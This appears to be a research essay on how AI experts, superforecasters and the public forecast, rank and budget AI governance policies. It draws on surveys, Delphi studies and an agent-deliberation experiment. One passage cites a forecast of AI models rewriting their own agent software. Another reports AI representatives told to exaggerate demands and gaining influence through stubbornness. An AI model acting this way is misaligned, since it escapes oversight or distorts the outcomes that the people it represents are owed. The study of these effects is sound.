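AI specialists and superforecasters mostly agreed on the direction of these effects. The median AI specialist and the median superforecaster both expected a job guarantee to raise participation by between one and two percentage points by 2030, and retraining to raise it by about one point. Both expected basic income to lower participation, superforecasters by one point and AI specialists by about one and a half. They disagreed more about the Manhattan Project. The median AI specialist expected it to add 0.4 or 0.5 points to annual growth, depending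 on how fast AI progressed, while the median superforecaster expected 0.1 or 0.2.

These effects don't explain the support for the policies. Both groups thought the job guarantee would do most for participation and the Manhattan Project most for growth, yet superforecasters liked those two policies least. Half of them opposed the Manhattan Project. They may have thought the extra growth wasn't worth $120 billion a year, or worried about making AI progress faster, which the questions about effects didn't cover. The nuclear experts' low ranking of ending sole launch authority fits the same pattern. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to infer a budget from forecasts, because the forecasts may leave out what respondents care about.

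The groups differed most over whether any of this would happen. These are their median estimates of the chance that the United States would implement each policy, or something similar, by the end of 2026:

| Policy | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 20% | 5% |
| Retraining support | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 10% | 1% |
| Compute tax | 9.5% | 1% |
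| Job guarantee | 3.5% | 0% |
| Basic income | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The two groups again put the policies in almost the same order, with only the last two swapped. But the AI specialists' figures are at least three times the superforecasters' for every policy, and ten times for unemployment insurance. The superforecasters' figures probably deserve more weight, because the deadline was only about a year away and superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions like these about what governments will do. Large new federal programmes also seldom become law within a year of being proposed.

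### A workshop that mixed the two groups

An earlier project combined forecasters' and experts' judgements instead of comparing them. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from AI. About 20 people took part, in teams that included technical experts, policy experts and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters. On average only five or six people answered each question, and the published medians pool forecasters with experts, so they don't show whether the two groups agreed.

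The teams started from four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction. They identified developments that might push the world towards one scenario or another and asked how policies would affect them. One such development was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, then uses that capability to improve itself again. Participants focused on a modest version, where a language model rewrites the software that lets it act on its own.

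They put the chance of this at 90% without restrictions on how programs can call a model through its API (the interface other software uses), 67% with those restrictions, and 60% with both the restrictions and export controls on models. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release the weights of a model above a certain power. Metaculus concluded that participants were most optimistic about these two policies.

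Taken at face value, however, the forecasts imply that the combination would lower the chance of self-improvement much more than API restrictions alone. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance. So out of every seven cases with API restrictions, five would also have export controls, and in those five the chance of self-improvement is 60%. For the average over all seven to be 67%, the chance in the other two must be about 85%, because (5 × 60 + 2 × 85) ÷ 7 is roughly 67. API restrictions alone would then lower the chance only from 90% to 85%. The 85% can't be precise with so few respondents, but whenever a policy usually arrives with others, a simple conditional forecast for it also includes their effects.

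The workshop's median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 was 2%, so participants evidently thought that self-improvement of this kind would usually not lead to such a catastrophe, at least for some years. Even if every catastrophe began with self-improvement and the risk fell in proportion to the chance of self-improvement, API restrictions would lower that 2% only to about 1.5%.

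For other policies, participants mainly forecast the chance of adoption:

- 15% for limits on computing power by 2027.
- 15% for mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026.
- 7% for compulsory chip firmware that tracks usage by 2028.
- 16% for a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China would open large training runs to each other's scrutiny.

They also thought that limits on computing power could make the race more intense, because more companies might keep up with the leaders if the leaders couldn't pull ahead by using more chips. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 68% with the limits and 51% without. The team that considered this still expected the benefit of slower progress to outweigh the harm.

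Perhaps the most useful finding for a funder is that a policy's chance of adoption can change suddenly. Participants gave limits on computing power a 10% chance of adoption by 2025, rising to 30% if a moderate AI disaster happened first. (A public statement of concern from a senior official of a major power was enough to count as "moderate".) A campaign that looks hopeless today could succeed after an incident if it already has a draft law ready. A single forecast of adoption doesn't show this possibility, and someone allocating a budget would have to decide how much weight to give it.

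### Risk with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that provides estimates for many more risks, but it has no separate group of forecasters. It surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using a three-round Delphi process, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

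These are the experts' average estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome for four of the most severe risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

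The experts thought mitigation would help with all 24 risks but leave each with at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Of these four risks, they expected mitigation to reduce the risk from competition by the largest proportion, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks a race causes the other problems. But each expert rated only risks in their own area, so a difference between two rows may reflect who answered as well as what mitigation can do.

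The absolute numbers are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments such as the XPT, which Saeri and colleagues note produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They attribute the difference partly to the definitions, since the XPT required about 800 million deaths and theirs required more than one million. Their threshold was effectively even lower, because $100 billion in financial losses also counted as catastrophic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities* values 12,000 deaths at roughly that sum, so an expert thinking about financial losses was judging a far smaller disaster than one thinking about deaths. The figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can raise. They are therefore not evidence that experts are hundreds of times as worried as superforecasters about the same event.

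The main difficulty for policy is that the scenario didn't specify the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they feared that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different packages. For example, one expert might have pictured compulsory testing and strict liability, while another pictured a voluntary code. The scenario also stipulates that the efforts are cost-effective, but a funder needs to find out whether they are.

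The experts had to choose between risks only once, when each picked the three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. Part of that difference is probably due to who answered, since this time every expert could choose from all 24 risks.

### From forecasts to a budget

On present evidence, experts and superforecasters agree more about which AI policies are better than about how much to expect from any of them. In the economic study, AI specialists and superforecasters ranked policies in nearly the same order, both by support and by chance of adoption, but gave very different probabilities of adoption. The nuclear results were similar. In the biorisk study, however, the two groups also gave similar estimates, at least of how large the danger is.

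Two groups can rank policies in the same order and still split a budget differently. Scepticism about adoption changes the split only if it lowers some policies' chances proportionally more than others', as the superforecasters' did. The AI specialists thought retraining support only slightly more likely to be adopted than better unemployment insurance (11.3% against 10%), whereas the superforecasters thought it three and a half times as likely (3.5% against 1%). Suppose the two policies would do equal good, and a campaign would raise either one's chance of adoption by half. Under logarithmic returns, someone with the AI specialists' medians should give retraining 53% of the money, and someone with the superforecasters' medians should give it 78%.

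That calculation had to assume the campaign's effect because none of these studies reports how much a given sum would raise a policy's chance of adoption. They also don't report how quickly the returns to a campaign diminish, or how much respondents thought others were already spending on it. Without those figures, a forecast of a policy's effect isn't enough to determine how to allocate additional money.

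Estimates of the policies' effects are also incomplete. The biorisk and Delphi studies estimate how packages of policies would affect the risk of catastrophes, while the economic study estimates how single policies would affect growth and employment. There is no common scale for comparing a percentage point of labour force participation with a lower chance of an epidemic. Estimates are even scarcer for the four policies in the $100 million example. For an international agreement, there is the 16% chance of a treaty estimated by a handful of people at the workshop in 2023. The four studies don't separately estimate how outside testing, chip enforcement or incident reporting would affect catastrophic risk, or how likely each is to be adopted.

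## What happens when people must choose between AI governance options?

Many AI governance surveys ask people which measures they want without asking for forecasts. Specialists want nearly all of them. In spring 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Even the most opposed practice, a rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing ones, had only 16.2% against it.

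Answers ran from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", and 32 of the 50 practices had averages between 1.3 and 1.7. Two of the four policies in the $100 million example resemble practices on this list. Outside audits of models scored 1.8, and reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other companies scored 1.7. Respondents could still have wanted to give the two very different amounts of money.

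The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. That is enough time to decide whether audits sound like a good idea, but not to think about who would choose the auditors or what would happen if a model failed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. They also didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice, so one respondent may have been thinking of next year and another of the period just before general AI arrives.

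They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", which is reasonable because they mainly wanted to find practices with broad support that other people could turn into detailed standards. But they also suggest that American regulators could use the findings to prioritise policies. The survey is much less useful for that, because specialists supported almost all fifty practices, and a regulator with the staff to enforce only five would get little help choosing among them.

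The least popular practices were telling other companies before releasing a powerful model (0.4), the rule against big jumps in capability (0.6), and letting rivals' researchers examine a model before release (0.7). Each would require a company to hold back a product or share information with a competitor. Respondents may have rated these lower because the sacrifice was obvious from the statement, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

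A survey can also ask about funding without forcing a choice. In late 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* collected answers from 107 people with knowledge of the field on how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. Asking about funding is closer to setting a budget than asking about agreement is, but respondents didn't have to take money from one goal to fund another.

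### Wanting a policy and expecting it

One way to get more out of ratings is to ask several questions about each policy. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, did this with 29 European experts in a two-round Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi process that aims to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. Most of the experts were academics, policymakers or think-tank staff. In the first round, they rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for four of them:

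| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance through treaties or international bodies by 2030 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI, such as citizen panels | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Severe safety restrictions on larger, more capable models in the next few years | 3.3 | 2.7 |

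Ojanen and colleagues describe a "desirability-probability gap", in which the policies experts most want seem the least feasible. The table only partly supports this. The experts wanted treaties and citizen panels more than a powerful AI Office and thought them less likely. But of the four policies, they wanted restrictions on large models least and also thought them least likely. All four probability ratings are close to 3, the neutral point, so the experts were more unsure than pessimistic.

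Separate ratings help a funder distinguish a policy that experts dislike from one they like but don't expect to happen. They don't show how much a campaign would change a policy's chances, which the nuclear respondents had to estimate.

In the second round, the experts rated how important six things were for keeping EU rules on AI up to date. Enough resources for enforcement authorities averaged 4.4, while "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out products under supervision, averaged 3.4. So ratings can show priorities when people are willing to give some options low marks, but the 2023 specialists mostly weren't willing to do that.

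### Putting options in order

Ojanen and colleagues also had the experts rank five aims of AI governance from 1 to 5. Citizen participation came last, although the same group had rated it highly desirable. The researchers suggest that experts put technical regulation first when they have to choose, perhaps because participation seems hard to achieve.

Twenty-one experts ranked five aims. Ensuring that AI systems are transparent, fair and trustworthy came first, with an average rank of 2.81, and citizen participation came last, with 3.14. This difference is too small to show that the experts cared less about participation, since each average has a standard error of about 0.3. In another question, the experts chose the three most serious gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. The lack of ways for citizens and civil society to take part came second, behind the power of the largest American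 AI companies. How highly the experts rate participation seems to depend on the other options listed.

The average ranks also don't show how the experts disagreed. At least half of them ranked the safety of advanced models third. The aim of transparency and fairness had almost the same average, but its ranks were more spread out than if everyone had ranked at random, so many experts must have put it near the top and many near the bottom. A funder who saw only the averages would treat the two aims alike, despite the experts' disagreement about transparency and fairness.

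Some experts complained that the ranking questions were difficult because they thought several options were equally important, so the researchers used only ratings in the second round. But on one rating question, some experts used each number only once, as if they were ranking, and the researchers had to leave out the results. The complaint about rankings is a good argument for budgets, because an expert who thinks three aims matter equally can give them equal shares instead of having to invent an order.

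Civil society groups have tried a longer ranking. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025), in *10 AI Governance Priorities*, had 44 organisations rank ten measures. A first place earned 10 points, a second place 9, and so on. These are the average scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" that ban certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems | 7.25 |
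| Compulsory independent audits, and checks on companies' safety commitments with penalties | 6.52 |
| Plans for managing an AI crisis | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including groups from the Global South | 4.73 |
| Support for the international network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
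| "AI for Good" projects in areas such as health and climate | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections in AI governance | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

These groups evidently had clearer priorities than the European experts. Jeanmaire and colleagues interpret a higher score as stronger consensus, but an average doesn't measure consensus. A score near 7 could mean that nearly every organisation ranked red lines third or fourth, or that most ranked them first and the rest ranked them near the bottom.

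The low scores are also hard to interpret. If all 44 organisations had ranked all ten measures, the scores would add up to 55 (10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1). They add up to 48.8, so some organisations left measures unranked. The shortfall is about the same as if every organisation had left out its bottom three. An organisation might leave a measure out because it opposes the measure, has no opinion or ran out of patience, and all three affect the score in the same way.

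Merging proposals probably affected the order too. The organisers combined 15 proposals into 10 to make voting easier, and the second measure includes both audits and penalties for companies that break their safety promises. A group that cared about only one of these would still have ranked the measure highly, so the two might have placed differently as separate entries.

The organisations were choosing what governments should act on most urgently. This is more like the nuclear study's ranking of policies for adoption than its ranking for funding. The organisations might have ranked the options differently if they had been allocating campaign money.

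### Why agents got a budget instead of a blank page

A researcher who wants to know how strongly people prefer one measure to another needs something like a budget. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a paper from researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could represent people in discussions about AI policy. The agents first wrote rules in ordinary language, without a budget.

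For the early tests, a language model created 368 fictional Americans, each with a life story. An agent interviewed each character and then spoke for it in a group of five. Each group discussed how to govern swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. After every round, a separate "Policy Writer" agent drafted a policy of three to ten rules. The discussion could last from 5 to 20 rounds, and the Policy Writer was supposed to end it once another round would make no difference.

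All 1,000 discussions ended after the fifth round, the earliest point allowed. Characters found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in other groups' policies 69% of the time. The policies were very similar, with 916 of the 1,000 requiring human approval for some kinds of action.

Agents could agree this easily because a list of rules can include nearly everyone's favourite. If one character wants human approval and another wants penalties for harmful agents, the Policy Writer can adopt both. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to budgets, which force a trade-off, and got more varied results. Language models played the characters, their representatives and the Policy Writer, so the quick agreement may also reflect how agreeable these models are. However, the human specialists of 2023 also approved of nearly everything.

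The new task covered six topics, each with four priorities. For AI and cybersecurity, the priorities were securing computer systems with AI, making companies pay when their AI is used in attacks, certifying companies' AI against security standards, and giving people better tools to protect themselves.

Some of the priorities are odd things to spend money on. For example, the topic of AI and biological research included both "freedom" for scientists to use AI without tight restrictions and "restrictions" on that use. It's hard to see what 30% of a budget would buy under "freedom", or what a government would do after funding both. The form also asked for percentages without giving a total sum. The shares are therefore better evidence of which values people would emphasise than of where they think money would do the most good.

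### How far apart are two budgets?

To see how much influence each character had, the researchers compared the budget it preferred before the discussion with the one its group ended up with. Their method is to find the difference for each priority, add up the differences and halve the total. They then subtract the result from 100 to get a similarity score. Suppose the respondent in the $100 million example joined a group that settled on a different budget:

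| Policy | Her budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Chip enforcement | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Incident reporting | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| International agreement | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 30. Half of that, 15, is the percentage of the money that would have to move to turn one budget into the other, so the similarity is 85. Halving the total avoids counting each point twice, since a point taken from one policy is added to another. Identical budgets score 100, and budgets that fund entirely different policies score 0.

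The similarity score would have been high even if the group had ignored her. Giving every policy 25% would still have produced a score of 80. The measure also doesn't account for how different the options are. On the biology topic, moving 15 points from "freedom" to "restrictions" counts the same as moving 15 points from "freedom" to "innovation", although the first is nearly a reversal and the second is a small change of emphasis.

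In 6,000 discussions where every representative ran on one of Google's Gemini models, the researchers compared characters' budgets with their own group's final budget and, as a baseline, with those of other groups on the same topic. The average similarity was 75.0% for their own group and 68.8% for other groups, so having a representative in the discussion brought the final budget about 6 percentage points closer to what a character wanted.

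### What gave an agent more influence

The main experiment used 5,947 discussions and representatives running on five models from different companies. The researchers randomly varied the instructions that characters gave their agents, along with the speaking order and the model. Almost everything they varied made a difference. The sizes below come from the Gemini discussions, where the same instructions also mattered:

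- **Length.** Each extra ten words per message brought the final budget about 0.36 points closer to the character's. Going from 5 words to 100 would therefore add about 3.4 points.
- **Stubbornness.** On a ten-point scale of cooperativeness, each step down added about 0.34 points, or 3 points from one end to the other.
- **Numbers.** Agents that argued for their character's exact percentages gained about 2.5 points over agents with no instruction to give numbers.
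- **Speaking order.** The last speaker in each round did 1.75 points better than the first.

Instructions to argue more analytically, with evidence and step-by-step logic, had no significant effect. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the best argument wins, at least when a language model writes up the outcome. But writing 100-word messages instead of 5-word ones helped a character over half as much as having a representative at all.

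An agent's influence also depended on its model. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude-Opus-5 had the most and those running on Mistral-Large had the least. If people chose their own AI representatives, people with access to better models might get more of what they want.

Some agents were told to exaggerate by asking for more than their character wanted. They did better than agents that weren't told to give numbers, but in the main experiment they did worse than agents that stated their character's real preferences. This doesn't prove that stating real preferences works better, because the exaggerating agents had to wait for the Policy Writer's first draft before making their demands, and this later start may partly explain why they did worse.

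These effects matter for any exercise where experts discuss their budgets before settling on one. People aren't language models, but a talkative and stubborn expert who speaks last could plausibly have similar advantages in a meeting. An organiser who collects everyone's budget privately before the discussion, as these researchers did, can at least see whose preferences the group's final budget matches.

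### How 746 people changed their budgets

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans. Each went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own. Participants were most satisfied with the direct discussion, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

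Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after the direct discussion and 13.9 after a discussion by their representative. If these figures use the same measure as before, the average change was about as large as the gap between the two budgets in the example above.

Some of that change was noise, because people who divide 100 points among four boxes twice in one sitting will rarely give the same answer, even if nothing happens in between. The experiment had no group that only filled in the form twice, so we can't tell how much was noise. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is better evidence, because noise should affect both about equally. It suggests that taking part in a discussion changes people's budgets slightly more than reading what a representative says on their behalf.

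These changes are a reason to give little weight to small differences between the public's budget shares. If one policy gets 28% and another 24%, a short conversation could easily reverse any one person's ranking of the two. Experts may change their answers less, since few people in the XPT changed their forecasts much even after months of argument.

### What is a better policy worth?

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI safety how they valued various things that money might produce, using exchange rates instead of a budget. The blogger discarded 11 of the 61 responses, mostly because people had failed a question that tested whether they understood the task.

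Respondents valued everything in terms of one additional technical safety researcher from a training programme such as MATS, which prepares people for careers in the field. The blogger chose this unit because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different amounts of money. These are some of the median values, worked out from ratios that readers pointed out in the comments:

| Outcome | Value in researchers |
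|---|---|
| A typical AI policy specialist | 0.7 |
| An AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A good video explainer | 2 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| An extraordinary AI policy specialist | 15 |
| A 5-point improvement in one big company's approach to safety | 20 |
| A 5-point improvement in American AI policy | 65 |

A "5-point improvement" in policy meant that the centre of the range of likely American policies would move from the 50th percentile to the 55th, on a scale from worst to best. Each respondent decided what counted as better.

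At these rates, the improvement in American policy is worth about as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, found this far too low. They argued that better American policy should be worth much more than 13 academics or 32 video explainers, because the American government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a budget of $6 trillion.

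One commenter replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2–5 million and seemed fairly influential. If $8 million spent on think tanks could improve policy by 5 points, it would make sense to value the improvement at $8 million. This reasoning is sound, because nobody should pay more for something than it would cost to get it another way. But the $8 million figure would then reflect how cheaply policy can be improved, not how much the improvement matters, and a funder who accepted the argument should keep giving money to think tanks until the next improvement cost more. The argument also depends on think tanks having that much influence, and another commenter asked for evidence of this.

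Others blamed the question. One commenter thought the government's competence on AI risk was close to zero, so a 5% increase would be easy to achieve. After reading the exact definition, the same person still leaned towards the video explainers but admitted not having thought about it much. With a definition this loose, two people who agree on everything that matters can give very different exchange rates.

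The survey also illustrates the difference between average and marginal value. A commenter familiar with MATS noted that $100,000, the blogger's rounded figure for the value of a researcher, was four or five times the cost of adding one person to the programme. Expansion would be a bargain if the next person admitted were as good as the typical graduate the survey had asked about, but another commenter objected that the next person would probably be weaker. The first commenter replied that mentors look for different things, so places don't go to the strongest applicants in order. A funder would have to settle this argument before using the exchange rate, because extra money pays for extra places.

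Because respondents valued everything in a single unit, they never compared an academic with a journalist directly, so the blogger couldn't check whether respondents' exchange rates were consistent. A commenter's analysis of the data provided some indirect evidence that people weren't answering at random. Respondents who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other policy work highly too, and the patterns were similar for outreach and technical research.

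Funders can't use these results to decide which policy to support. The survey asked about people, organisations and better policy in general, so someone who values better American policy as much as 65 researchers might want compulsory testing, tighter chip export controls or something else.

### Nobody has put the question to both groups

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study in which domain experts and superforecasters both divide money among AI governance policies. Anthis and colleagues had members of the public divide budgets. The grantmaking survey and the 2022 survey of funding goals recruited people who knew the field, but neither had a group of superforecasters or a fixed sum to divide.

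*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* describes a method for prioritising policies by computer, based on how much harm they reduce, what they cost and what the public thinks of them. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly combines and alters the best options found so far. The user sets the weight of each factor. This makes the trade-offs explicit, but experts and forecasters might well choose different weights.

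The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the kinds of experts and forecasters needed for a budget allocation study. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month. The panel mainly makes forecasts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Adding a question about how to divide $100 million would be a small change to the survey.

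## Who knows enough to judge an AI policy?

Adding a budget question to LEAP would be easy, but the answers would be only as good as the respondents' knowledge. Someone dividing $100 million among outside testing, chip enforcement, incident reporting and an international agreement needs to know five things, and no single profession knows them all:

- How large the risk is. AI researchers know best what the systems can do. But a disaster also depends on how criminals, armies and regulators behave, which superforecasters have more practice at predicting, so neither group is enough alone.
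- How far the policy would reduce the risk. Researchers can judge whether a test would catch a dangerous model, and policy specialists can judge whether a company could get round the rule. Superforecasters have no obvious advantage.
- How likely governments are to adopt it. This is closest to the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Policy specialists know more about the obstacles, but they may be too hopeful about ideas they have worked on for years.
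- What others already spend on it. Grantmakers and policy specialists know most about this, and a survey's designer can help everyone else by printing the figures on the form.
- What extra money would change. Policy specialists who have run campaigns or worked for legislators have the most relevant experience, though even they rarely learn whether a bill would have passed without them.

The size of the risk matters least for dividing the budget, even though people argue about it most, because it multiplies the value of all four policies equally. The speed of AI progress matters more, because a law that takes two years to come into force can't address a danger that arises within a year.

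In the economic study, AI specialists gave all six policies a higher chance of being adopted by the end of 2026 than superforecasters did. Anyone can score those forecasts in January 2027 as a small test of how well each group judges adoption.

### Who was right about AI progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 people. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have ranked near the bottom of the 100.

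The two groups did differ on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

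Progress surprised both groups, but the experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. The four questions are closely related, though. Anyone who foresaw how quickly language models would improve would have done well on all of them, so the experts' success is weaker evidence for the value of expertise than four separate successes would be.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they work on, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen.

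Earlier contests also make it hard to say that experts predict AI progress better than forecasters do. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had professional forecasters predict scores on difficult AI benchmarks, and he later ran a follow-up. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected too little progress both times, and experts underestimated it even more.

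Individual XPT participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a reason for a budget survey to combine many people's forecasts instead of searching for the best judge.

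### What LEAP's members expected in 2026

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. LEAP's members answered questions about AI timelines in April and May, and about AI risks in May and June. These are some of the results, as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
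|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median length of task AI can do by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length as the time a human expert would need for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of both groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

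Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence. In both groups, the median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The superforecasters changed their minds more than the experts did. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Willingness to revise is useful in a subject that changes this quickly, although the superforecasters also started from a lower rating.

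Experts' estimates of the largest risks depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. For the same catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. People who misjudge the speed of progress will therefore probably misjudge the size of the risk, especially the near-term risk.

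The panel also forecast something close to a policy: whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 50%. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released the models. A funder would still care that the government had intervened, even though forecasters are scored only on the event in the question.

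LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. Its 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the organisers look for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the median answers are a good guide to the advice a government would hear. A budget survey could make better use of the same people by asking the computer scientists what a test can detect and the think-tank staff what a legislature will pass.

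### Being right about events and being right about policies

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the Forecasting Research Institute would like to know which panel members are most accurate about AI, and what they believe about other subjects. That would help with forecasts of AI progress, but it might not help much with the larger risks, because XPT participants who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about catastrophes than those who did badly.

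It would help even less with a policy's effect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risks badly, because feedback comes slowly and short-range events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find. With policies, even waiting doesn't solve the problem, because if Congress requires outside testing, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

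Respondents will learn very little from the outcomes they do see. Suppose one respondent thinks testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 3%, and another thinks it would do nothing. If testing becomes law and no catastrophe follows, the evidence hardly favours either view, because the first respondent had given that outcome a 97% chance and the second 96%. To distinguish a 3% risk from a 4% risk, a conventional trial would need more than 5,000 worlds with the law and as many without it.

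Smaller effects are easier to measure, and the laboratory trial with novices is a rare case where people forecast an effect and then saw a result. Superforecasters predicted the novices' success rates, with and without language models, far more accurately than virologists did. But the superforecasters' median forecasts implied that the models would double a novice's chance of success, while the virologists' implied an increase of only a third. In the trial, novices with models did slightly worse than those without. The superforecasters were therefore, if anything, further off on the ratio between the two rates, which is the quantity that matters for a policy. The trial was too small to establish the true ratio, so it illustrates how people who predict the rates well may still misjudge the ratio, but it doesn't settle which group judges effects better.

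A forecaster can also build a good record by expecting things to stay as they are. This habit helps in judging whether Congress will pass a bill, since most bills fail, but it doesn't help in judging what a bill would do if it became law.

Some evidence also suggests that people are less disciplined when nobody will check their answers. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the XPT participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people search for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed. Someone forecasting how much a treaty would reduce the risk by 2045 has almost no chance of being embarrassed by the result.

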